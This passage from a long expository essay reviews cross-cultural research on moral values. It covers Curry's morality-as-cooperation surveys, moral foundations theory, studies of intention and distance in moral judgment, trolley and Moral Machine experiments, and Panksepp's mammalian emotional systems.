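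These solutions may be instincts, customs or institutions. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that the theory makes no specific claims about what is innate and what people learn. Curry and his co-authors replied that the theory is about the function of morality, and that researchers can derive predictions about psychology from it. So even if all societies agreed completely, that would not show whether these values come from inherited psychology, culture or institutions.

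### Praise in sixty societies

Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular peoples). They took an existing random sample of 60 societies from six regions, including the Mbuti of central Africa, the Highland Scots and Korea. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers gathered every paragraph that the archive's indexers had filed under ethics or norms, then searched for more with keywords. This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, published between 1704 and 2009.

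Two authors read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven kinds of conduct as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had judged relevant. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For fair division, kappa was 0.14, because the third coder counted any praise of sharing, while the authors counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute. The three resolved their differences by discussion. All of their disagreements were about whether a passage expressed approval or disapproval at all, not about which of the two it expressed.

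In the end, 761 paragraphs yielded 962 observations, of which 961 were positive.

| Conduct | Problem it helps to solve | Observations of approval | Societies where observed (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | Allocating resources to relatives | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Coordinating for mutual benefit | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | Exchanging favours without exploitation | 151 | 43 |
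| Being brave | Settling a conflict by displaying strength | 101 | 32 |
| Deferring to superiors | Settling a conflict by giving way | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | Reaching a bargain | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting prior possession | Avoiding fights over ownership | 218 | 54 |

The single negative observation concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approved of respecting property. Curry and colleagues interpret the exception as a display of dominance outweighing respect for property.

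The coding rules make the near-perfect score less surprising. A passage could count as approval if it merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights", since these words already suggest something good. The rule for property covered theft from one's own group "at least", so a people who praised raids on their neighbours would not necessarily contradict the theory.

On average, the coders found 4.4 of the seven values in each society. An ethnographer who never mentions bravery may have been interested in something else, so a missing value doesn't show that people lacked it. Curry and colleagues found more of the values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43), and they attribute much of the variation to uneven coverage. But a correlation of that size accounts for only about 18% of the variance, so much of the rest could reflect real differences between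 societies.

The evidence is also much stronger for some values than for others. If a quarter of the world's societies condemned fair division, nine societies chosen at random would still all approve of it about 8% of the time (0.75⁹). If a quarter condemned respect for property, the chance that 54 randomly chosen societies would all approve of it would be less than one in a million. Fairness has the weakest support of the seven values, though it matters to the official choosing between her cousin and a better-qualified stranger.

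### Moral words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies using a program that counts words. They listed words and phrases for each kind of conduct and its opposite, such as "fealty" for deference and "free riders" for failing to reciprocate, and asked colleagues for more. They then expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words. This added many irrelevant terms, so two of the researchers independently checked every entry. The program then calculated what percentage of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs indexed under ethics belonged to each list.

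To test the dictionary, the researchers compared its results with the earlier hand-coding of 2,436 paragraphs from the original 60 societies. Each value's word list predicted the hand-coding for that value better than any of the other six lists did. When the researchers converted the scores into yes-or-no predictions, these matched the hand-coding about 80% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most paragraphs contained none of the seven values. Human coders found family values in 138 paragraphs. The program flagged 579, only 110 of them correctly. A program that always answered "no" would have been right about 94% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

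The program also found fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, compared with 15% in the hand-coding, and in 43% of the 196 additional societies. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably makes similar errors in both groups, because moral words are about equally common in each. They infer that the true prevalence is also similar. This extrapolation from the first study is reasonable, but it is not an independent count.

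A word count cannot distinguish praise from blame either, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" receive the same score. The larger study therefore shows only that ethnographers discussed these subjects in most societies. The systematic evidence that people approved of the conduct still comes from the original 60 societies.

Differences between regions accounted for at most about 5.5% of the variation in how often any type of moral word appeared, and differences in how people made a living accounted for at most about 2%. Some averages still differed considerably. Words for heroism, which in this study included generosity, made up 0.91% of the text about European societies but 0.27% of the text about North American ones. When societies were grouped by how they made a living, these words were most common in descriptions of pastoralists,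 at 0.78%. Family words made up 1.26% of the text about intensive farmers and 0.68% of the text about hunter-gatherers.

Both sets of figures can be correct because most paragraphs contained no words from any given list. Paragraphs therefore vary so much that differences between regions look small, much as wide variation among individuals makes differences between countries look small. A word's frequency also doesn't directly measure how much people care. Property words were rarest in commercial economies, at 0.04%, compared with 0.15% to 0.19% under other ways of life. This probably doesn't mean that people in commercial societies care least about property. Ethnographers may mention it less where they take it for granted.

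Alfano and colleagues read some of the passages and found several apparent counter-examples. Bedouin, Pashtuns, Greek shepherds and the Wogeo of New Guinea all admired certain daring thefts. The researchers explain these cases, like that of the Chuuk, as competition between bravery and respect for property.

The !Kung, foragers in Botswana, don't fit this explanation as well. Their ethnographer reported that they didn't value fighting, had no ideal of brave masculinity and regarded healers as their heroes. The passage reporting this mentions no competing value that outweighed bravery. The !Kung may have admired other forms of courage, and failing to prize bravery is different from condemning it. But even if no society condemns bravery, it doesn't follow that every society praises it.

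### Who chose the categories?

Both studies looked for seven kinds of conduct that the theory had already identified, so they could not show how much of morality concerns cooperation. The theory also influenced which passages the researchers read. A supplement to the 60-society study lists search terms including "loyalty", "revenge", "courage", "thief" and "nepotism". Curry and colleagues also read everything indexed under ethics or norms, which reduces this bias. Only 22% of the paragraphs they collected expressed approval or disapproval of any of the seven kinds of conduct. They also found moral concern with hard work, honesty, chastity, hospitality and the behaviour that gods and ancestors expect.

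Bloom argued that people everywhere moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, and that cooperation does not explain why. He said that people's outrage at a man having sex with a pig has little to do with the man being a bad cooperator. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave the Indian prohibition on killing cows as another example.

Curry and his co-authors replied that sexual rules may solve problems of cooperation between mates and their rivals. Infidelity, for example, breaks an agreement, and pursuing another person's partner resembles theft. They suggested that people may protect cows because they see the animals as family or are grateful for what cows provide. These explanations are possible, but they present them as hypotheses for later research. If researchers can reinterpret any taboo as cooperation after the fact, the theory rules out very little.

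A survey of morality that covers cooperation but leaves out sex would also tend to make societies look more alike. The supplement cites an analysis of World Values Survey data from about 90 countries, in which differences between countries accounted for 9% of the variance in judgments about cooperative matters, such as lying, and 22% in judgments about reproductive matters, such as homosexuality.

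Curry's seven categories don't give violence a category of its own either. Bloom suggested that the wrongness of hitting someone might be closer to the core of morality than bravery or respect for possessions. Curry and his co-authors replied that harm is not a basic moral category, because people condemn an unprovoked attack but may approve of punishment or self-defence.

*Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether existing theories cover the full range of moral concerns outside the West. Instead of starting with a theory's categories, the researchers tried to derive categories from traditional societies' own lists of acts believed to bring divine punishment.

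### Moral foundations

In 2004, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced a rival account, moral foundations theory, which includes some concerns that Curry's list omits. Its best-known version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its proponents think humans inherit a tendency to form quick moral intuitions about each of these, and that cultures build different moralities from those intuitions.

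*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review that compares the two theories, argues that morality as cooperation neglects disgust, which moral foundations theory covers under purity. Curry and his co-authors reply that people moralise disgust only when it helps solve a cooperative problem, such as disposing of corpses that could spread disease. They also object that moral foundations theory has no separate foundations for kinship, reciprocity, bravery or property.

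Researchers usually measure the foundations with a questionnaire. In one comparison of internet users, 2,258 people from Asia and 104,893 from Western countries gave nearly identical answers. The largest gap, on loyalty, was 0.08 standard deviations, so the two distributions overlapped by about 97% if they followed bell curves. But people who answer questionnaires online may not be typical of their societies, especially where few people have internet access.

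Researchers have also found problems with the questionnaire's measurement invariance. Its questions do not group into the five foundations consistently across cultures, or even between religious and non-religious respondents, so two groups with the same loyalty score may have different attitudes.

A revised questionnaire, published in 2023, performs better across cultures. It divides fairness into equality and proportionality, the principle that rewards should match contributions. Two people who both value fairness may support opposite decisions if one means equality and the other means proportionality. But the revision still starts from categories that researchers chose. Interviews in the Middle East have suggested another candidate category, *qeirat*, a Persian term close to honour that involves protecting female relatives, partners, the wider family and the nation.

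### The same values in a different order

The official's dilemma falls under two of Curry's categories. His codebook lists preferential treatment of one's family as an example of helping kin. It also lists dividing the gains of a joint enterprise impartially or by contribution, rather than showing favouritism, as an example of fairness. The later dictionary includes "cronyism" among its words for unfairness. Hiring her cousin would therefore count as a virtue under helping kin but a vice under fairness.

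Imagine two countries where people praise both loyalty to relatives and fair treatment of strangers. Suppose that hiring the cousin does 2 units of good for kin and 3 units of harm to fairness, and that people judge the decision by weighing one against the other. In the first country, they give kin a weight of 0.7 and fairness a weight of 0.3:

(0.7 × 2) − (0.3 × 3) = +0.5

They approve of hiring the cousin. In the second country, people reverse the weights:

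(0.3 × 2) − (0.7 × 3) = −1.5

They condemn it. A coder reading ethnographies of the two countries would record the same result for both, because both weights are positive. Societies that agreed on all seven values could still rank them in 5,040 ways, not counting ties.

Curry and colleagues say they could not measure how strongly people held the values or how they resolved conflicts between them, but their impression was that societies ranked the values differently. Some seemed to put family above the wider group, and others did the opposite. In some, the duty to take revenge was overwhelming, while in others the desire for solidarity outweighed it. Besides the Chuuk case, they recorded 18 examples of conflict between the values, including nine between family and group. None was between family and fairness, so the study has no direct evidence about how people resolve the official's dilemma.

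Even people within one tradition can disagree about such conflicts. In his comment on the study, the philosopher David Wong noted that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian philosopher Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when they conflict. Neither had to deny the importance of family or justice to reach his conclusion.

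People also prefer different versions of the same value. Smith and Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another, and both then judged how to divide the earnings fairly. The player who had worked more thought pay in proportion to work was fairer, while the other preferred equal shares. Likewise, the cousin and the stranger could each sincerely call a different hiring rule fair.

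People can also praise fairness without expecting it of one another. In one Greek village in the archive, people assumed that nobody, not even a brother, could be impartial when their own interests were involved. They relied on drawing lots, which made favouritism practically impossible.

Curry's theory also predicts that people will give priority to the kinds of cooperation that benefit them most under local conditions. For example, people who depend on relatives for protection and income would put family first, while those who often deal with strangers of equal status would care more about fairness. Neither study tested this prediction, which would require checking whether people's rankings of the values vary with conditions such as family size, mobility, trade and warfare.

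## Do people everywhere judge the same act in the same way?

Ethnographies show what people praise but seldom how two societies would judge the same act. To find out, researchers describe an invented case to people in several societies and change one detail at a time, such as whether a man took a stranger's bag on purpose or by mistake. In most places studied, intention, necessity, distance and the way a harm comes about shift judgments in the same direction, but by much more in some societies than in others. People disagree more about acts that offend without hurting anyone.

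### Accidents and intentions

Suppose the official appoints her cousin without knowing they are related. Most people in Western countries would probably blame her less than if she had known, and many psychologists assumed that people everywhere would do the same. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies, including the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania; the Himba, herders in Namibia; and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in western Ukraine.

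Each participant heard four stories, in which someone struck another person, poisoned a village's water, took another person's bag or ate a forbidden food. In some versions the perpetrator acted on purpose and in others by accident. Other versions left out his intention but gave him a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Motives affected judgments about as much as stated intentions did, so the researchers combined the two into "high intent" and "low intent" categories. On five-point scales, participants rated how bad the act was, whether the perpetrator deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

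Across all societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 5. If an accident had a 50% chance of being rated above some point on the scale, the same act done with high intent would have about an 83% chance. The effect was largest for theft, where high intent multiplied the odds by 20. The factor was 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo, where the effect was not quite statistically significant.

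The societies differed considerably in how much intent affected their judgments. The gap between people's ratings of high-intent and low-intent acts was 1.80 standard deviations in Storozhnitsa, 1.35 in Los Angeles, 0.85 among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea and only 0.08 on Yasawa. Intent had no significant overall effect among the Himba either, and the Hadza gave it little or no weight in judging theft and poisoning. The Martu of Australia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Karo Batak of Indonesia fell between the extremes.

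In Barrett and colleagues' statistical model, high intent would multiply the odds of a harsher rating by about 3 in a society one standard deviation below the average in sensitivity to intent, and by about 8 in a society one standard deviation above it. The results for a particular act in a particular society are much less certain. Sites had an average of 32 participants, and only about 16 at each site judged the high-intent version of a given story, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

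People also judged a man who hit someone for a reason that might excuse him. In every society where the researchers asked, people largely excused him if he was fighting off an attacker, or if he needed to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people also judged him much less harshly if he had a history of mental illness or had mistaken a playful scuffle for a real fight. On Yasawa, these two excuses made no difference. No society excused a man because he sincerely believed that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy.

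Bystanders can see an attack or a fire, but not a delusion or a mistaken belief. The Yasawans may therefore have been willing to consider a man's circumstances but not his private thoughts. This would fit anthropologists' reports that people in parts of the Pacific consider it impossible or improper to guess what others are thinking.

In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016) doubted that the answers were comparable at all. He pointed out that the Yasawans had rated every act in the intention stories equally mildly, and suggested that they may have thought the proper way to answer was to point to the middle of the scale. He also noted that the theft took place among strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another. In a comment on Sperber's essay, Barrett granted that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted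 the stories.

Still, the Yasawans can't have been answering entirely by rote, because they treated self-defence and necessity differently from the other reasons for hitting someone. A later study by Rita McNamara and colleagues, described in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021), also supports the original finding. Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harm more harshly than Fijians of Indian descent and North Americans did, though they still considered a failed attempt to harm someone somewhat bad, so they did not ignore intentions altogether.

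### Why intentions might matter less

Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, looked for an explanation in family life. They asked an ethnographer from each of the ten sites about practices such as cousin marriage, clan membership and collective ownership of land. Coders who did not know the hypothesis then used the answers to score each society on kinship intensity, the extent to which family and clan ties organise people's relationships.

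People in societies with more intensive kinship distinguished less between intended and unintended acts. The table shows the gap in severity between the two kinds of act, in standard deviations, that Curtin and colleagues' estimates imply at three levels of kinship intensity.

| Violation | Kinship intensity one standard deviation below average | Average kinship intensity | Kinship intensity one standard deviation above average |
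|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.47 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Physical harm | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Poisoning | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Food taboo | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The trend for the food taboo could be due to chance. People condemned deliberate violence about equally at every level of kinship intensity, but they tended to judge accidental physical harm more harshly where kinship was intensive.

Curtin and colleagues suggest that knowing a person's character is less useful when birth already determines whom you will work with, marry and defend. Arguments about motives can also divide a community. In *Mental states*, a review of research on intention and moral judgment, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) point out that two groups can more easily agree that one man caused another's death than on whether it was murder. According to an old ethnography that Curtin and colleagues quote, every killing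 among the Nivkh of Siberia called for clan vengeance, whether or not it was intentional.

The explanation is plausible, but it is based on a correlation across only ten societies, and Curtin and colleagues registered their hypothesis after some preliminary analysis of the data. Kinship also leaves much unexplained. The Sursurunga and the Yasawans had the two highest kinship-intensity scores, yet the effect of intent was about ten times as large among the Sursurunga.

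Barrett and Saxe argue that people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and disregard them in others. They reject the idea that some cultures simply care less about what goes on in people's minds. Their best example comes from *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015), which studied how people in Madagascar reason about incest. People there believe that incest brings catastrophe on the community even if the couple did not know they were related. But if someone kills a neighbour's chicken, the same people care whether it was an accident. An accident calls for an apology and repayment, while a deliberate killing leads to a village assembly and punitive damages. American law also sometimes disregards intentions, for example by making people pay for injuries caused by their wild animals, however careful they were.

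Ethnographic records give some support to both views. Curtin and colleagues found usable information about strict liability in 38 societies and classified 16 of them as having some form of it, meaning a rule that gives accidental and intentional harm the same penalty. Barrett and Saxe reply that these rules mostly concerned homicide. They add that people in many of the same societies distinguished accidents from deliberate wrongs in other matters, or even within homicide, as the Igbo of Nigeria did between murder and manslaughter.

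The figures from the 2016 experiment don't quite support Barrett and Saxe's further claim that it shows situations matter much more than societies. The effect of intent varied about as much between societies (a variance of 0.26) as between violations (0.25). A further analysis found similar variation (0.23) specific to combinations of society and violation, such as theft in one society. The larger figure that Barrett and Saxe emphasise, 0.64, measures how differently societies rate the seriousness of each violation, regardless of intent.

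Kupfer and colleagues report that in newer studies, intent matters as much for disgusting acts as for harmful ones when people get equally clear information about intent in both cases. This holds even in Iran, where purity is an important moral concern. These results contradict the idea that people generally ignore intentions when an act is impure or disgusting, which had seemed to fit the weak effect of intent on judgments about a food taboo in the 2016 study. That effect may have been small because many participants, especially where kinship was weak, hardly minded the act even when it was deliberate.

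### Wrongs long ago and far away

The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that adults see rules about harm, rights and justice as binding on everyone at all times, whatever the authorities say, but see conventions, such as dress codes, as local and changeable. If he is right, people should think bribing a witness is just as wrong in a distant country as in their own.

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, reasoned that evolution should have made people less troubled by remote wrongs and by wrongs that local leaders approve of. They called this moral parochialism. Condemning people takes time and makes enemies, and its benefits, such as deterring wrongdoers and earning a good reputation, come mostly from the people one lives among.

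They tested the idea with 237 adults from California, Storozhnitsa and five small-scale societies, including Yasawa. Participants heard seven stories, among them a man beating his wife without provocation, a trader cheating a stranger, a bribed witness and a rape. They rated each act, then rated it again imagining first that a local authority had called it "not bad", then that it had happened long ago, and finally that it had happened far away in another society.

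In all seven societies, people on average judged an act less harshly if it happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval softened judgments significantly in four societies, and the other three showed weaker trends in the same direction. The Ukrainian villagers softened their judgments most and the Yasawans least, with the Californians in between. In *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial* (2016), the psychologists Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa objected that only a minority of participants had softened their judgments at all, and that even fewer had stopped calling the act wrong. They also thought the researchers should have simply asked whether each act was wrong.

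Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016) that their theory predicts that people will condemn distant wrongs less severely, but does not require anyone to find them acceptable. When they reduced the five-point scale to "bad" and "not bad", the effect remained in six of the seven societies. Participants who became more lenient outnumbered those who became harsher by more than 4 to 1 when an authority approved of the act, 9 to 1 when it happened long ago and 11 to 1 when it happened far away.

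These ratios probably exaggerate the effect. Anyone who first called an act "extremely bad" could only repeat that rating or choose a milder one, so even careless answers would tend to look like leniency. Asking about the same act four times may also have suggested to participants that their answers should change. But Fessler and colleagues point out that a scale with only two grades of badness would miss small changes, and that a short invented story is unlikely to affect people as strongly as a real crime nearby.

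Participants may also have answered for the people in the distant place or time instead of giving their own opinions. Fessler and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely to explain the results. People often believe that morals were stricter in the past, so participants answering for people in the past should have judged old offences more harshly. Participants also softened their judgments of some acts much more than others. A later comparison, *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (2022), found the same softening in Seoul and Los Angeles.

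The two sides are partly measuring different things. Someone may be less upset about a witness being bribed a century ago than last week, yet believe both bribes were equally wrong. The evidence from seven societies suggests that distance affects how severely people judge an act, but it doesn't show that most people think wrongness itself depends on time and place. *Folk Moral Objectivism*, a set of experiments published in 2021, found that people mostly regarded an act as objectively wrong, and wrong everywhere, when they saw it as unjust, and did so much less often when they didn't. People in the intention study refused to excuse a man for his unusual moral beliefs, which also suggests they thought some standards applied to him whether or not he accepted them.

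Closeness to the wrongdoer has the opposite effect from closeness to the event. According to the research that Kupfer and colleagues review, people judge a wrong less harshly when a relative or friend commits it than when a stranger does, and they think it right for others to be equally lenient. But they object to favouritism when someone's role demands impartiality, as when a professor chooses between a student who is a relative and one who is not. The official who hires her cousin is in a similar position. However, most of these findings come from Western countries, where people particularly emphasise impartiality, so we can't infer from them whether people elsewhere would condemn her.

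### One life for five

Philosophers have long used an imaginary runaway trolley to study when people will accept harming one person to save others. In the switch case, someone diverts the trolley from a track with five people on it to a side track, where it kills one. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. In the footbridge case, someone pushes a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Each act kills one person and saves five, but in the loop and footbridge cases the person's death is the means of saving the others, and the footbridge case also involves physical force.

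Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, put all three cases to people online. On average, 81% accepted the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country, although acceptance rates varied substantially. Awad and colleagues concluded that basic features of human thought explain the order better than cultural norms do.

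Bence Bago and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, varied physical force and intention separately in 45 countries. In the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries, people were less willing to accept sacrificing one person to save others when it required physical force. In the Western group, force mattered more when the killer used the victim's death as the means of saving the others. Bago and colleagues could not establish whether this was also true in the other two groups.

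Westerners usually judge it worse to cause a death by acting than by failing to act. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) reports the same pattern in Russia, but also cites a study in which rural Maya judged the two equally bad. The Maya did share the view that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

Arutyunova and colleagues also cite figures on one version of the trolley problem: 81% of Americans thought it permissible to kill one person to save five, compared with 63% of Russians and 52% of Chinese. In their own study, 327 Russians and 332 people from the United States, Britain and Canada each judged 30 such dilemmas. The Russians were less accepting of sacrifice overall, but the difference between the two groups accounted for only about 3% of the variance in people's average ratings, about as much as age did. The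 comparison is imperfect because the participants were volunteers on a website, and the Russian sample was younger and included many more women.

One proposed explanation for differences between countries is relational mobility, the freedom people have to choose and replace their friends and partners. Awad and colleagues found less acceptance of sacrifice in countries where relational mobility was low. They suggest that people who can't easily find new friends avoid seeming willing to sacrifice the ones they have. But the relationship may not extend to small communities. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that a population of small farmers in Nicaragua was highly accepting of sacrifice, even though such communities tend to be close-knit and organised around kinship. Bago and colleagues found no strong association between trolley judgments and how individualistic or collectivist a country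 was.

### Whom should a car spare?

The largest collection of moral dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. The possible victims differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

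People worldwide had especially strong preferences for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being saved was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their average preferences, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. People in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Indonesia, had a weaker preference for the young. Those in the Southern cluster, which included many Latin American countries, had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and physically fit characters.

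Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from countries with greater economic inequality favored high-status characters more strongly. People may learn to respect traffic rules where governments enforce them, but wealth or inherited customs could also explain the differences in how visitors judged illegal crossing.

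The huge number of decisions makes the estimates precise, but the sample was not representative. Visitors chose to take part, needed internet access and were disproportionately young, male and university-educated. They may resemble one another more than they resemble their compatriots, in which case the study would understate differences between countries. The clusters also depend on averages, and the method would sort countries into groups even if their preferences differed only gradually.

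The website also forced visitors to choose a victim. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) gave people the option of treating the potential victims equally, and most preferred that the car ignore features such as age, sex and status. A forced choice between a young person and an old one can therefore show whom people would rather spare without showing that they think age should decide who is spared.

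### Offences without a victim

In all these dilemmas someone may get hurt. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993), Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked instead about acts that were offensive but apparently harmless. In one story, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her toilet with it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. The researchers interviewed 360 adults and children, richer and poorer, in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. To see whether people regarded the acts as moral wrongs in Turiel's sense, they asked whether anyone should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would be acceptable in a country where it was customary.

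Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, judged them morally wrong. Among those who condemned the acts, feelings about an act predicted judgments better than beliefs about whether it was harmful. Haidt recounts in *The Righteous Mind* (2012) that social class made much more difference than city, and that educated people in all three cities resembled one another more than they resembled their poorer neighbours.

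Turiel and his colleagues had already offered an explanation for similar findings from India, where the anthropologist Richard Shweder found that people condemned a widow for eating fish. Many believed the meal would offend her dead husband's spirit, so they may have shared the American view that harming others is wrong and differed only in their beliefs about who gets hurt. Haidt and his colleagues had anticipated this objection by asking participants whether the act harmed anyone. When Haidt's team excluded those who said it did, the differences between the groups grew larger. This is good evidence against Turiel's explanation for these stories, though it relies on people being able to say what harm they have in mind.

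*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* concludes from such research that the distinction between morality and convention does not apply to Indians and Brazilians, which is too broad a claim for Brazil. In Haidt's study, the better-off Brazilians, like the Americans, distinguished between pushing another child off a swing and refusing to wear a school uniform. The poorer children in Recife considered both acts wrong everywhere. The evidence suggests that many people recognise the distinction but disagree, even within one city, about which acts are matters of morality.

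Shweder's own explanation was that people draw on three kinds of ethics. Autonomy protects individuals and their rights, community protects the group and its members' duties, and divinity protects the soul and the natural order. The review reports that Westerners rely mainly on autonomy, while people in Eastern countries also appeal to community. Someone who thinks only in terms of autonomy will see nothing wrong with cutting up a flag she owns, but someone who also cares about community may see it as an insult to the nation.

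In the 2025 survey of everyday norms in 90 societies, those that put more emphasis on care and liberty than on purity tended to be more permissive overall, particularly about behaviour that people consider vulgar. But they were less permissive about behaviour in situations where it could have bad consequences for others. Comparison with data from twenty years earlier suggests that norms have become more permissive in general, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

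## Which values come from the body and from childhood?

The adults in these studies had lived in their own societies for decades, so we can't tell from their judgments which values they would have developed in any society. To find out, researchers have studied other mammals, which share much of our anatomy but have no laws or religious teaching, and children, who have had less time to learn. The animal studies are relevant to the embodied component of values, and the child studies mainly to the developmental component. Together they provide good evidence for inherited drives, some for an inherited readiness to learn norms, and much less for inherited values.

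### Seven emotional systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp (1943–2017) spent nearly fifty years mapping the brain circuits behind mammals' emotions. He concluded that all mammals share at least seven emotional systems, whose names he capitalized to distinguish them from everyday emotions. According to *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, SEEKING moves animals to search for resources, RAGE to compete for and defend them, FEAR to escape bodily danger, LUST to find mates and reproduce, and CARE to nurture their offspring. PANIC is the distress of separation, which keeps animals close to their companions. PLAY moves the young to wrestle and chase each other, through which they form bonds and learn social limits.

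*The Neuropsychoanalytic Approach* recounts how Panksepp stimulated particular areas of animals' brains with electricity or chemicals and observed what the animals did. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, he also used lesions (damage to a chosen area), gave animals drugs and measured their brain chemistry. If an animal attacks whenever a current reaches a certain spot, activity there is enough to start an attack, at least in that setting. If animals with damage to the same spot stop attacking, that spot is probably necessary for attacking. Recording which areas are active during a fight would reveal less, because the activity might be a result of the fight.

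The circuits lie mainly below the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that is especially large in humans. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* describes them as homologous in every mammal studied, with similar anatomy, chemistry and functions. If that is right, the circuits are far older than any human culture.

Panksepp also claimed that animals feel these states. His main evidence was that they learn to switch on stimulation of some of these areas and to avoid stimulation of others. He also discovered that rats make high-pitched sounds in play, which he interpreted as laughter.

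The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, known for studying how rats learn to respond to threats, objects that a circuit can control defensive behaviour without producing fear. People's bodies can react to a threatening picture shown too briefly for them to notice, even though they report no fear. LeDoux therefore calls these circuits "survival circuits" and keeps the word "fear" for a conscious feeling that he thinks depends on the cortex. On his view, a rat may have the same circuit as a frightened person without feeling fear.

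The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that each emotion has its own brain circuit. A rat facing a threat may freeze, flee or attack, and it uses different circuits for each. She thinks people construct emotions such as fear and anger from more general feelings, such as being tense or uncomfortable, using concepts they learn from others.

Panksepp's stimulation experiments are good evidence that the circuits do more than trigger reflexes, since animals will work to change the circuits' activity. They are weaker evidence of feeling, because an animal might learn to repeat an action without being conscious of anything. LeDoux's objection matters fairly little for an account of values, because an inherited tendency to protect one's young could contribute to a human value whether or not a rat feels tenderness. Feldman Barrett's objection is more serious, because if people need learned concepts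 to feel pity or shame, then culture has already contributed to the emotions that are supposed to make up the embodied component. But even she can accept that mammals inherit dispositions to defend themselves and look after their young.

### From care to parental duty

CARE keeps parents attached to their offspring through the long period when young mammals depend on them, which makes it the most obvious candidate for a drive that has become a value. But a parent's duty differs from the drive. A father who feels no tenderness at four in the morning may still think he ought to get up for the baby, and his relatives may criticise him if he doesn't. People also condemn neglectful parents whose children they have never met. And the drive doesn't determine whether a good parent sends a daughter to school or arranges her marriage, when the duty ends, or whether an uncle shares it.

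Panksepp's model allows for this gap. *Toward a Machine Learning Predictive-Oriented Approach to Complement Explanatory Modeling*, which presents a psychiatric questionnaire based on the model, explains that a young child's emotional systems have only weak links to particular things in the world. Individual and cultural experience builds these links. The official who must choose between her cousin and a better-qualified stranger may feel something like CARE towards the cousin, but she had to learn who her cousins were and what people in her country owe them.

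The same drive can therefore support opposite norms. Two mothers may both want to protect their sons, but one beats hers because she believes that only obedient children grow up safe, while the other refuses to hit hers because she believes it would damage him. Even *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016), which builds on Panksepp's work, describes mammalian values as only one ingredient of human values.

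Still, the drive probably makes some norms easier to maintain than others. CARE supports a norm that parents should feed their own children, but it works against a norm that they should treat every child in the village alike. This could help explain why Curry and his colleagues found approval of helping kin in most of the societies they surveyed.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

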